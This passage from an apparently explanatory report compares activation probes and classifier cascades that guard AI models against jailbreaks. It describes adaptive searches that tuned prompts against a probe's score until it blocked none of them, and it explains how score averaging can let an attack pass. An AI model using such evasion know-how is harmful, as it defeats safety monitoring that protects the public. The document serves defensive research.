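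The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the one built from Haiku 4.5. The attack success rate was about 1.4% when the probe read every layer and higher when it read fewer. Averaging the scores and weighting the loss each helped, and combining them worked best. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other guards did, which matters for a service that many chemists and biologists use.

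The probe depends on the computation of the whole protected model, so this result is not a clear case of a tiny guard matching a large one. Because a probe uses that model's internal representation of the text, it could avoid the capability gap that weakens a small guard outside the model.

Smaller models show a similar effect. In a static test of harmful content, *Safety Beyond the Interface* reports an F1 score of 82.7 for a 12.6-million-parameter probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The 7-billion-parameter WildGuard scored 84.4. The benefit may depend on the protected model and how the developer trains the probe. In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the protected model's size.

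A probe depends on the model whose representations it uses. A company that uses a model only through an online service usually can't read its activations, though it can run a small detector on the text. A model upgrade also changes the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on a base model ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well on two kinds of successor model as on the base model. But a threshold set on one dataset didn't suit another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A developer may be able to keep an old probe after an upgrade, but would still have to check its refusal rate.

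### Attacks tuned to a probe

Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. The test on the 7,000 exchanges can't confirm this, since the red-teamers did not aim those attacks at the probe.

Results on open models are a reason for caution. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a probe that read one layer of Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, with a threshold that blocked 1% of a set of ordinary instructions. The probe separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but it blocked none of the 100 prompts that an automated search had tuned against it. A separate 8-billion-parameter guard blocked 96% of the prompts tuned against that guard.

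The comparison gives the large guard an advantage, because the search could test every candidate against the probe but tested them against the slower guard only at intervals. Another kind of attack succeeded against the large guard 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first kind. Even so, a result of zero shows that a good score on a static test can be almost useless as evidence of a probe's robustness.

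*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports a less extreme failure. A probe that read a Llama model's answers caught every attack of two kinds but only 65% of the variants that a search had selected because the probe scored them low.

These attackers could use the probe's score or verdict in their search, while participants in Anthropic's bounty could not see the score. Anthropic's probe also reads every layer of a far more capable model. The failures on open models therefore suggest that the production probe's robustness depends partly on keeping its scores secret, but they don't show that it is easy to fool. The probe's robustness matters more than an ordinary guard's because an attack that fools the probe never reaches the larger classifier.

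### Adding the probe's score to the classifier's

For exchanges that do reach the second stage, Anthropic uses both guards' scores. Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of the form

z = α · z₁ + (1 − α) · z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are the two guards' scores before the sigmoid. Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either guard alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only a little, although it required much more computation than the probe.

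The researchers attribute this to the guards making different errors. They ranked the red-teaming exchanges by each guard's score and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings did with each other. This resembles Yang's finding about rules and language models, since the probe and the external classifier also use different information.

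Cunningham and colleagues chose α to minimise attack success on the same exchanges they used for the test, which tends to exaggerate the gain, though probably only slightly, because α is a single number and equal weights did almost as well. The rank correlation is also an indirect measure of shared misses. Each guard catches nearly all the exchanges, so the correlation mostly reflects how the guards rank attacks that both would catch. Because the attacks were static, the test doesn't show how often an attacker could find a prompt that gets past both guards.

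Averaging the scores also differs from letting either guard block on its own. The production system gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Suppose the threshold for blocking is zero, the probe scores an exchange 1 and the classifier scores it −4. The combined score is −1.25, so the exchange passes even though the probe alone would have blocked it. Because a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a weakly positive probe score, averaging keeps refusals down but gives up some of the protection of letting either guard block.

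### Costs and refusals in production

Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. They ran it as a shadow deployment, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

The table compares it with Anthropic's earlier systems. Computation is relative to the oldest of the four.

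| System | Computation | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The earlier formula for average compute explains the last step. The first stage uses almost no compute, so nearly all of the system's compute goes to the 5.5% of exchanges it escalates, or about 0.055 units per exchange averaged over all exchanges. The older cascade used 0.433 units, about eight times as much, which matches the ratio of 27.8% to 3.5%. The bounties found too few serious vulnerabilities to show whether the newer system was weaker or stronger than the older one.

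Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers. The same guard would add a larger percentage to the cost of a model that is cheaper to run.

Anthropic also describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than the 0.38% of its original classifiers. Most of that drop came before the probe, since Anthropic's later version of the separate input and output classifiers already refused only 0.073%. The production system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the older cascade. The probe's main benefit in everyday use is therefore that it needs little compute.

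### Probes at Google and OpenAI

Other developers have adopted similar designs. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) claims to be the first to pass a probe's uncertain cases to a language model. Google DeepMind then developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) and report that the findings informed Google's deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini.

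These probes read only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas Anthropic's probe also reads the answer. The cascade allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends anything in between to a prompted language model. The probe can therefore block a prompt by itself, but an attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the language model.

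The table compares the probe that the researchers selected with three Gemini models prompted to act as guards.

| Guard | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Published jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 6.1% |
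| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 13.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 3.0% |

The probe missed fewer published jailbreaks than any of the language models, but it missed about twice as many rewritten attacks as Flash. Flash did better than the cheaper Flash Lite in every column. Pro, the most capable of the three, missed more attacks than Flash but also flagged fewer harmless requests, so part of the difference may come from how readily each model flags a prompt.

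The rewritten attacks, which the researchers call "adaptive red teaming", are closer to a static test because Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request only once, without feedback on whether a guard had caught it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The probe's design mattered a great deal on the very long prompts, which contained up to about a million tokens, mostly harmless computer code. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks, because a short harmful request barely changed the average. The selected probe averages its score over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, much as Anthropic's probe smooths its scores over a short stretch of text. Training on long prompts also helped, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

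Passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, and some cascades beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That is reasonable for a service where attacks are rare, but a lower error therefore doesn't show that the cascade stops more attacks.

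Cunningham and colleagues describe a different kind of first stage in OpenAI's 2025 systems. A fast classifier checked only whether a text concerned a sensitive topic, such as biology, and sent matching texts to a second classifier that used more compute. Recognising a topic is easier than judging whether a request is dangerous, so a small model may do it well. But the first classifier may not recognise an answer as biology if it uses harmless-sounding names for dangerous materials, and would then not send it to the second.

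OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers for sensitive subjects, newly added to Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in that family. These classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI also scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs in real time. It reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The increase could come from lower thresholds as well as from better classifiers, and OpenAI describes its approach as deliberately conservative. Because the safeguards also interfere with harmless work, OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.
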